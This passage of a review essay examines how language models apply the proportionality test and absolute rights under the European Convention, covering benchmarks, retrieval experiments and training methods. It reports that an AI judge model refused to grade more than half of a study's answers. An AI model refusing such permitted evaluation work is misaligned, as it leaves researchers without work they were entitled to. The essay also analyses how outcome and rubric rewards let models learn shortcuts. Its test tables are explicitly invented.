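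Some scenarios may also not involve the right they are named after. Half the scenarios for each right were meant to describe a minor restriction, but a minor case of slavery is hard to imagine. In the slavery scenario that Samway and colleagues reprint, the government requires people to do three months of community work after they finish their education, with a stipend, housing and exemptions for hardship. Article 4 of the European Convention bans slavery absolutely, but it has a separate rule on compulsory work, which does not cover military service or normal civic duties. Lawyers could disagree about whether this programme breaks that rule, but a model that accepts the programme is not accepting slavery.

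The instructions for writing the scenarios required GPT-4.1 to show the government limiting one right "while upholding another right". This framing suits dilemmas about privacy or movement, but it also presents torture as a trade-off, even though the law does not treat it as one.

An emergency cannot justify torture, so if models were more willing to accept torture when an emergency had been declared, as they were with severe restrictions in general, that would be evidence that they weigh the ban on torture against other interests. Checking this would require the ratings for individual scenarios, because Samway and colleagues' published breakdown by emergency combines all the rights.

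*Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* presents a pilot for HumRightsBench, a set of scenarios for testing models. Its developers say that no benchmark yet assesses whether models can reason correctly about human rights. They adapt a standard method of legal analysis (issue, rule, application, conclusion) by replacing the conclusion with proposed remedies. Human rights lawyers annotated the scenarios. Scoring the issue and the rule separately could show when a model applies the wrong test to an absolute right, if the scenarios include pairs that differ only in the type of right.

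No published experiment seems to isolate that error.

### A paired test for the wrong kind of right

The simplest way to test a model would be to change how much the public stands to gain from a restriction and see whether the verdict changes. The cases need to include both absolute and qualified rights, because a model that always finds a violation would get a perfect score on absolute rights alone. The following cases are invented.

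| Right | First version | Second version | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill-treatment, Article 3 | A state deports a harmless man to a country where he faces a real risk of torture | The same man has planned a bombing | Violation in both |
| Ill-treatment, Article 3 | A rich state keeps prisoners for a year in cells with two square metres each | A state that cannot afford more prisons does the same | Violation in both |
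| Family life, Article 8 | A state deports a harmless man with a partner and young son; he faces no risk of ill-treatment | The same man has planned a bombing | First: probably a violation. Second: probably none |
| Belief, Article 9 | A ministry makes staff renounce their faith, to look neutral | It does so after religious riots | Violation in both |
| Liberty, Article 5(1)(e) | Police hold a dangerously drunk man overnight without considering whether to take him home | He has no home, and no shelter or hospital will take him | First: violation. Second: probably none |
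| Liberty, Article 5(1)(f) | A state holds an asylum seeker for seven days to decide his claim quickly; he would probably have absconded | He would certainly have attended his interview | No violation in either |

Cases about overcrowded prison cells may be a better test than cases about torture. Developers train models to refuse to help with or approve of cruelty, so a model may reject torture in every version of a case without applying the law. Overcrowding is less shocking, and a state's excuse that it has no money sounds reasonable. A model that rejects torture but accepts cramped cells on grounds of cost is still weighing the right against the state's resources.

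Suppose a researcher builds 50 pairs about absolute rights and 50 about qualified rights, and lawyers agree that the greater public danger should change the verdict in all the qualified-rights pairs but none of the absolute-rights ones.

| Model (invented) | Absolute pairs in which the verdict changes | Qualified pairs in which the verdict changes | Difference between the two shares |
|---|---|---|---|
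| Always finds a violation | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0% |
| Weighs every right | 40 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 10% |
| Identifies the right first | 0 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 90% |

A model may wrongly weigh torture against public safety but always conclude that the danger is too small to justify it. Checking only the verdicts would miss this error. A researcher could test for it by raising the stakes from one life to a thousand and then a million. If the verdict changes, the model was weighing. If it never changes, a marker still has to read the reasons, because a model that calls torture disproportionate reaches the same verdict as one that correctly says no aim can justify torture.

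The choice of LLM judge also matters. Samway and colleagues switched from Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-4.1 because Claude refused to grade more than half of the answers. In a test about torture, an LLM judge might refuse most often on the answers that matter most, and dropping those answers would make the result misleadingly clean.

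## What instructions, retrieved legal texts and training change

A model might apply the proportionality test more accurately if the prompt spells out the steps or includes legal texts, or if the model is trained further. In one experiment on freedom of assembly, adding legal texts raised outcome accuracy, while spelling out the steps hardly changed it. The evidence on training comes from other areas of law.

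### Thirteen assembly cases

In *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026) gave seven model set-ups 13 cases under Article 11 of the European Convention on Human Rights and asked whether the state had violated freedom of assembly. The facts came from short summaries that the Court's Registry sends to the parties before the judges decide, so these facts contain less hindsight than those in the Article 10 experiment, which came from finished judgments.

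The sample summary in the paper concerns a gathering on the highway to the Habur border gate in Turkey. Police dispersed it with water cannon because nobody had declared it to the authorities, and one demonstrator, Sevahir Bayındır, fractured her hip. The summary then lists questions for the parties, including whether there was an interference and, if so, whether it was "prescribed by law and necessary". If the other summaries have the same form, even the barest prompt contained most of the Court's steps.

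The researchers ran everything three times under each of six conditions:

| Condition | What the model received besides the summary |
|---|---|
| Bare facts | Nothing |
| Stated doctrine | A description of the steps under Article 11, and 16 questions to consider |
| Passages | Extracts from the Court's guide to Article 11 that resemble the summary |
| Graph | Questions, decisions and examples from a map of the same guide |
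| Both | The extracts and the map material, in separate sections |
| Organised outline | A plan for the judgment that GPT-5 had drawn up from both |

Of the 16 questions in the stated-doctrine condition, three concern legality and seven concern legitimate aims, one for each aim, although states rarely lose on the aim. Only one question covers the whole of necessity in a democratic society. The prompt's explanation of this step is that the measure must "on balance, be necessary" and that the state has some discretion. It omits suitability and milder measures.

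### Two ways of finding the law

Retrieval means finding relevant legal passages and adding them to the model's input before it answers. For the passages condition, the system worked as follows:

1. It cut the guide into blocks of three numbered paragraphs.
2. It turned each block, and the case summary, into an embedding. This is a long list of numbers, and texts on similar subjects get similar lists. It then picked the 60 blocks closest to the summary.
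3. A keyword search picked 60 blocks that shared distinctive words with the summary.
4. It merged the two rankings by giving each block 1 / (60 + its rank) for every ranking it appeared in.
5. A small model compared the best 30 blocks with the summary more closely, and the top 20 went into the prompt, up to a limit of 12,000 tokens.

The fourth step favours blocks that both searches found. A block ranked tenth on both lists scores 2/70 (about 0.029), while a block ranked first on one list but missing from the other scores 1/61 (about 0.016).

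This method looks for paragraphs that resemble the case summary. For the Habur gathering, it would probably find paragraphs about undeclared demonstrations and blocked roads. If the state's real problem were that nobody could look up the law, the relevant paragraphs might rank low, because the summary hardly describes the law. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Judicial Requirements for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, make a similar point about precedents. A judge comparing two cases has to decide which facts matter legally, and cannot do so from similar wording alone.

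For graph retrieval, Engel and colleagues built a knowledge graph, a network of labelled items and the links between them. The graph has four stages of analysis at the top (applicability, interference, justification and consequences) and, below them, 18 elements, such as foreseeability and public safety, each with its own questions. They then used a language model to link decisions, factual examples and legal findings from the 27 parts of the guide to these elements.

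For each new case, a model read the summary and chose three to seven starting points on the map. A program followed the links up to five steps from those points and collected what it found, treating the nearest decisions as the main authorities. Finally, a model removed whatever looked irrelevant and, from memory, added summaries of the remaining decisions.

If the model starts from "prescribed by law", it will reach the material on accessibility whatever words the summary uses. But the map is unbalanced in the same way as the list of questions. It has three elements under legality and seven under the aims, but it does not divide necessity in a democratic society into suitability, milder measures and balancing.

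For the organised outline, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort first listed the legal questions the case raised. It then added quotations and paragraph references. Finally, it marked each element as critical, important or routine and named the questions that would decide the case. It was told not to predict the result. The model under test had to write a judgment that answered every question in the outline.

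### Effects on outcomes

Given only the facts, the models matched the Court in about 73% of cases. Stating the doctrine added 2 percentage points, which is not statistically significant. Passages added 7 points, the graph added 14, the two together added 17, and the organised outline added 23.

The averages conceal large differences between models. This table converts the published accuracies into the average number of cases that each set-up got right, out of 13:

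| Model set-up | Bare facts | Stated doctrine | Passages | Graph | Both | Outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.3 | 10 | 13 | 11.3 | 13 | 11 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 10 | 13 | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 10 | 8 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 13 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 11 | 12 | 7 | 11 | 10 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13 | 12 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 | 11 | 13 | 12 | 13 | 13 |
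| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 5 | 5.1 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| Average accuracy | 73% | 75% | 80% | 87% | 90% | 96% |

Retrieved passages raised three models to a perfect score, but they reduced GPT-5's accuracy at high reasoning effort from 85% to 54%, a loss of four cases. At low effort, GPT-5 lost two cases. The cause is unclear because the published results do not show whether GPT-5 accepted restrictions that the Court had condemned or condemned ones that it had accepted. A court using GPT-5 could have made its system less accurate by adopting passage retrieval because of the average gain.

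Stating the doctrine also had mixed effects. GPT-5 at low effort got two fewer cases right, while Gemini 2.5 Flash got two more. The small average effect is consistent with the Article 10 experiment, where a prompt listing the steps improved the ratings of the reasoning but not the outcomes. The effect may also be small because the list of questions was uneven, so it is weak evidence that a better description of the test would not help.

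### How far the gains can be trusted

Engel and colleagues report 819 observations for each condition, but 13 cases, seven set-ups and three runs make only 273. The extra rows apparently come from three LLM judges who each graded every answer. Their grades of the reasoning don't affect whether the verdict is correct, so for outcome accuracy each answer's three rows contain the same information as one.

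Even 273 overstates the number of independent observations, because the same 13 cases recur throughout. Nearly all the numbers in the table are whole, which suggests that the three runs seldom produced different verdicts. Engel and colleagues partly account for this by also calculating errors that treat all answers to one case as a group. With these errors, the rough 95% ranges for the gains are 1 to 14 points for passages, 3 to 26 for the graph, 5 to 29 for both and 9 to 36 for the outline. Retrieval probably helped on these cases, but the ranking of the methods is much less certain.

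The paper also does not report in how many of the 13 cases the Court found a violation, so readers cannot compare the models with a majority baseline. If the number was ten, a program that always answered "violation" would score 77%, more than the models averaged when given only the facts.

Some models may have memorised the test cases during training. Only DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o had training data that ended before the Court decided them. Both improved when given passages from the Court's guide, so memorisation cannot explain their gain. However, the passages came from the guide's 2025 edition, and the Court decided the cases after October 2023, so the guide may cite some of them. Engel and colleagues do not mention removing the test cases from it. If the guide does cite a test case, the search would probably rank the relevant paragraph highly because it describes the same events, and the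 model could read the answer there.

In the other conditions, it is even harder to rule out that the models remembered the decisions. GPT-5's training data extends to September 2024, and it wrote the outlines for all the models, including the two older ones. In the graph condition, a model added summaries of decisions from memory. Engel and colleagues argue that retrieval would not have improved a model that was simply recalling the decisions. That rules out perfect recall, but legal texts about similar events could also help a model recognise a case it only partly remembers.

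The outline gave GPT-4o another model's analysis as well as more law. GPT-4o did very well with it, but GPT-5 had already worked out which questions would be decisive. A fair comparison would include outlines that GPT-5 wrote without any retrieved text. The researchers preregistered the other four conditions and added the outline and the stated doctrine later, so the largest gain comes from a condition outside their original plan.

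### What the reasoning scores reward

LLM judges also scored the reasoning on eight criteria, such as legal accuracy, analytical depth and use of precedent. Their marks make up 85% of an "answer score", and automatic measures, including similarity to the real judgment, make up the rest. None of the criteria corresponds to a single step of the test, so the experiment cannot show whether retrieval made models skip fewer steps or stop confusing necessity with balancing.

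The largest improvements were in precedent quality and source transparency, which make up 25 of the judges' 85 points. These gains are unsurprising because the marking scheme gives points for references to specific paragraphs, the retrieved texts contain such references, and the prompt for the organised outline includes an instruction to use them. The judgments became easier to check, but a precise citation may still not support the argument, as GPT-5.4's use of *Animal Defenders* in the Article 10 experiment showed. The available judges also overlapped with the models under test, and the study reports no marks from lawyers for comparison.

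The paper then combines the answer score with a score for the retrieved texts (the context score), but it defines this composite inconsistently. Under the stated formula, the composite is 75% answer score and 25% context score in the four retrieval conditions, and equals the answer score in the other two. But the published composites for those two are three-quarters of the answer score. For example, GPT-5 at high effort with bare facts has an answer score of 0.747 and a composite of 0.561. The calculation apparently used a context score of zero where no texts were retrieved. In a note under one of the regressions, the composite is defined differently again and includes whether the verdict was correct.

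| Condition | Average answer score | Published composite | Composite by the stated formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare facts | 0.636 | 0.477 | 0.636 |
| Stated doctrine | 0.637 | 0.478 | 0.637 |
| Passages | 0.679 | 0.624 | 0.624 |
| Graph | 0.713 | 0.647 | 0.647 |
| Both | 0.713 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Organised outline | 0.780 | 0.702 | 0.702 |

Under the stated formula, passages and the combination of both methods would score slightly below bare facts. The answer score is a fairer comparison. By that measure, every form of retrieval still helps, but the gains are smaller than in the published composite scores. The outline's advantage over bare facts is 0.144 on the answer score, compared with 0.225 on the published composite.

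A smaller oddity in the accuracy figures is that the paper lists standard deviations such as 0.002 even where a model got everything right, so its right-or-wrong scores should not vary. The table may reflect some processing of the verdicts that the paper does not explain.

### Does better reasoning go with the right outcome?

Raina and colleagues found almost no correlation between the quality of GPT-5.4's reasoning and the correctness of its predictions about Article 10. The assembly experiment showed a modest link: a 0.1 rise in the composite score was associated with a rise of about 4.3 percentage points in the chance of a correct verdict. A randomly chosen correct answer had a higher composite score than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

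The scoring problem may explain part of this link. Answers written without retrieval were less often correct and also lost a quarter of their composite score, so pooling all the conditions would produce a link even if better reasoning made no difference within any of them.

Higher-scoring answers were more often correct when models had only the facts, but less often correct when they also had passages or both kinds of retrieval. Engel and colleagues suggest that retrieved law makes up for weak reasoning and does little for strong reasoning. A simpler possibility is that the negative link reflects differences between models. With passages, and again with both kinds of retrieval, only the two GPT-5 set-ups and Gemini 3 Pro got any cases wrong, and they had the three highest average composite scores. The link therefore may not show whether a given model's better-reasoned answers are more reliable.

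Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows the opposite pattern. It got every case right in five of the six conditions, but had the lowest or second-lowest answer score in all of them.

The prompt also required the verdict before the reasons, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran without a separate phase of hidden reasoning, so their written reasons could not have improved their verdicts. Asking for the reasons first would be a better way to find out whether working through the test makes these models' decisions more accurate.

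### Describing the law and deciding a case

A model can also state the law well without applying it well. Engel and Kruse (2025), in *LLM as a Law Professor*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi K2 each write a commentary on freedom of assembly under Article 11. In Germany, such commentaries are standard reference works in which lawyers summarise the case law on a provision by legal question. The Court's database contained 1,198 decisions that discuss Article 11.

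Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, compared the commentaries with the guide by the Court's Registry. It rated them about as good or better on content and structure, and better on citations, but more repetitive. Engel and Kruse, both lawyers, also found them convincing. This suggests that models can summarise doctrine, although most of the evidence again comes from an LLM judge.

Engel and Kruse then checked whether the commentaries helped Claude 4 Sonnet decide cases. With no extra material, the model matched the European Court in 88% of real cases, and neither the guide nor any commentary raised that figure. Because the model may have remembered those decisions, they also gave it cases from the German Federal Constitutional Court and asked it how they would be decided under Article 11. Accuracy without extra material was much lower. The machine-written commentaries gave better results than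 the guide, but all the results were far from perfect. Some mismatches may not be errors, because the European Court never decided these cases and might have disagreed with the German court.

The leaflet example shows the difference between the two tasks. A commentary can correctly report that a court must consider milder measures. To decide the case, a model has to notice the ten-metre strip, work out how clear it would keep the exits, and judge how much the remaining difference matters. Commentaries draw on judgments in which someone has already done this.

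The lack of improvement on real cases is consistent with the later experiment, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 also had no room to improve because it got all 13 cases right when given only the facts. The gains in that experiment came from models that had started with lower scores.

### Learning from outcomes alone

Researchers can also change the model itself. The simplest method is to show it the facts and results of many cases and adjust it until it predicts the results well. Aletras and colleagues (2016) predicted Strasbourg decisions from words and short sequences of words. Later systems used neural networks, but many still learned from the results of cases.

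A label of "violation" or "no violation" shows whether the model's answer was right, but not why. Suppose a collection has 600 cases against state A, 90% of them violations, and 400 against state B, 40% of them violations. Always answering "violation" gives 70% accuracy. Answering "violation" for A and "no violation" for B gives 78%, so training will reinforce this shortcut, which a model can learn without considering any legal question.

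*Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (Santosh, Xu and colleagues, 2022) found that models trained on Strasbourg outcomes relied on features of this sort. The likelihood of a violation varied with the respondent state and the length of the facts. The word "represented" was also a strong clue that a case was labelled a non-violation. The 2019 dataset gives that label to inadmissible cases, whose facts nearly always began with a standard sentence giving the applicant's name, nationality and lawyer. In other judgments, this information was in a separate section that the dataset left out.

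To reduce the problem, Santosh and colleagues used simple decision trees to list the most predictive words, and an expert on the Court marked the legally irrelevant ones. They then trained the main model alongside a second component, which learned to predict the irrelevant features, such as the respondent state, from the main model's internal representation of the case. The main model was trained to predict outcomes while making those features harder to predict. After this training, the passages it relied on more closely matched those that experts considered relevant.

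This training removes some bad reasons for a decision without teaching the model good ones. The model could ignore which state is the respondent and still fail to apply the rule that an unlawful interference is a violation whatever its benefits.

### Checking each step

Step-by-step supervision gives feedback on the reasoning as well as the result. Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried this on Hong Kong court cases in *LegalReasoner*. Their system, built on Llama 3.1 70B, identifies the points in dispute and then reasons about them in steps. A separate verifier model scores each step. If the score is below 0.5, the system classifies the error as one of eight types and tries to correct it. It looks up statutes and precedents if the step misapplies a legal principle, and returns to the evidence if the step conflicts with the facts.

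The verifier learned from three scores, each between 0 and 1:

- Correctness: does the step fit the facts and follow legal logic?
- Progressiveness: does it move the analysis towards a judgment?
- Potential: if a model continues from this step several times, in what share of the attempts does it reach the court's actual decision?

GPT-4 assigned the first two scores by comparing the step with the court's reasoning and judgment. The step's final score was the lowest of the three, so a step would count as an error if only three of ten continuations reached the court's result, even if its correctness score was 0.9.

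The outcome therefore still influences the marks for the steps. If a verifier were trained this way on *Tergek v Türkiye*, many continuations from a step pointing out that the statute does not mention printouts would end in a finding of a violation. Since the majority found none, the verifier would learn to treat this step as a mistake, although the dissenting judges made the same point.

Shi and colleagues' results are still good. Agreement with the courts' decisions rose from 72.4% for an ordinary fine-tuned Llama model to 80.3% for the full system. It was 74.5% without the checking and correcting, which therefore account for most of the gain. On 160 steps that people labelled by hand, the verifier agreed with them 85.7% of the time. Removing the potential score lowered that figure to 78.3%, a larger drop than removing either of the other scores caused. In these cases, at least, whether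 a step tends to lead to the court's result is some indication of its quality.

This may not carry over to human rights, because the collection of 58,130 cases covers civil and criminal law generally, and the published results do not separate out cases about restrictions on rights. The facts also contain a good deal of hindsight, because GPT-4 expanded them using the court's reasoning and judgment so that they would contain enough to support the decision. GPT-4 and legal experts then checked that the facts did not reveal the decision. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels contain errors and that the method may work less well in other legal systems.

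### Training on legal rubrics

A rubric, a list of criteria for marking an answer, can supply the reward score in reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers, each gets a score, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *LexReward*, used rubrics to train Qwen3-8B, a small model, on Chinese law. One of their rubrics covers the order, completeness and correctness of the reasoning steps, and whether the answer repeats itself. They used rubric scores to build pairs of better and worse answers, trained a reward model on those pairs, and used it to train Qwen3-8B. For comparison, they trained another version with a reward based on the final result. These are some of the scores on Chinese tort cases, which are claims for compensation for harm:

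| Part of the answer | Original model | After learning from example answers | Then trained on outcomes | Then trained on rubric-based rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | 42.1 | 39.4 | 37.9 | 39.6 |
| Liability | 34.3 | 35.1 | 35.6 | 35.2 |
| Final judgment | 26.5 | 36.1 | 37.6 | 38.5 |
| Overall, including four other parts | 53.6 | 56.0 | 55.3 | 56.4 |

Training on outcomes improved the model's final judgments but made it worse at citing the right statute, which is a risk to expect when the reward ignores how the model reached its answer. The rubric-based reward did better overall, but only by about one point, and its statute score was still lower than the original model's. An LLM judge gave all these scores, so a one-point difference is weak evidence.

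In *LexReward*, where a task has fixed steps, a simple program can check whether they are all there and in the right order. The proportionality test looks ideal for this, but some steps matter only if the restriction passes an earlier one. Consider three invented answers about the vague version of the leaflet by-law, which says only "near the station":

| Answer | Reward for the outcome | Reward for having legality and all four stages | Reward for the correct consequence |
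|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the by-law too vague, declares a violation and stops | 1 | 1 of 5 | 1 |
| Finds it too vague, continues through every stage and declares no violation | 0 | 5 of 5 | 0 |
| Finds it clear, continues through every stage and declares a violation because the fine is too high | 1 | 5 of 5 | 0 |

A reward for completeness would train the model to choose either wrong answer over the correct one. Adding a reward for the outcome would not be enough to fix this, because the third answer would score highest.

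The rubric needs conditional items, such as "if the by-law fails legality, the answer finds a violation for that reason". *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026), a paper on combining rubric items into a single reward, sorts legal criteria into core requirements, optional extras, penalties and "activation" items. Activation items are similar to conditional items because they determine whether another criterion applies. In a proportionality rubric, passing the legality step would activate the criteria for the later stages. The type of right could also be an activation item, so that an answer about torture would earn nothing for balancing. Under the instructions for sorting the criteria, activation items should be rare, but a proportionality rubric would depend on them.

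*LegalEvolver* (2026) applies a rubric to legal research. It compares successful and failed attempts at the same case to learn which search queries led to better judgments, then rewards a model for good queries as well as for the result and format. As in *LegalReasoner*, outcomes partly determine what counts as a good step. *LegalEvolver*'s rubric covers criminal charges and sentences.

None of these papers reports results for training on the proportionality test. The German constitutional judgments that Lüders and Stohlmann labelled would be a reasonable place to start, because their labels separate necessity from balancing and those of the larger Strasbourg collection do not. Researchers would also need examples of restrictions that fail at each stage of the test. If nearly all the restrictions in the training examples failed at balancing, a model could learn to write a balancing paragraph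 and declare a violation, and it would score well on the rubric almost every time.
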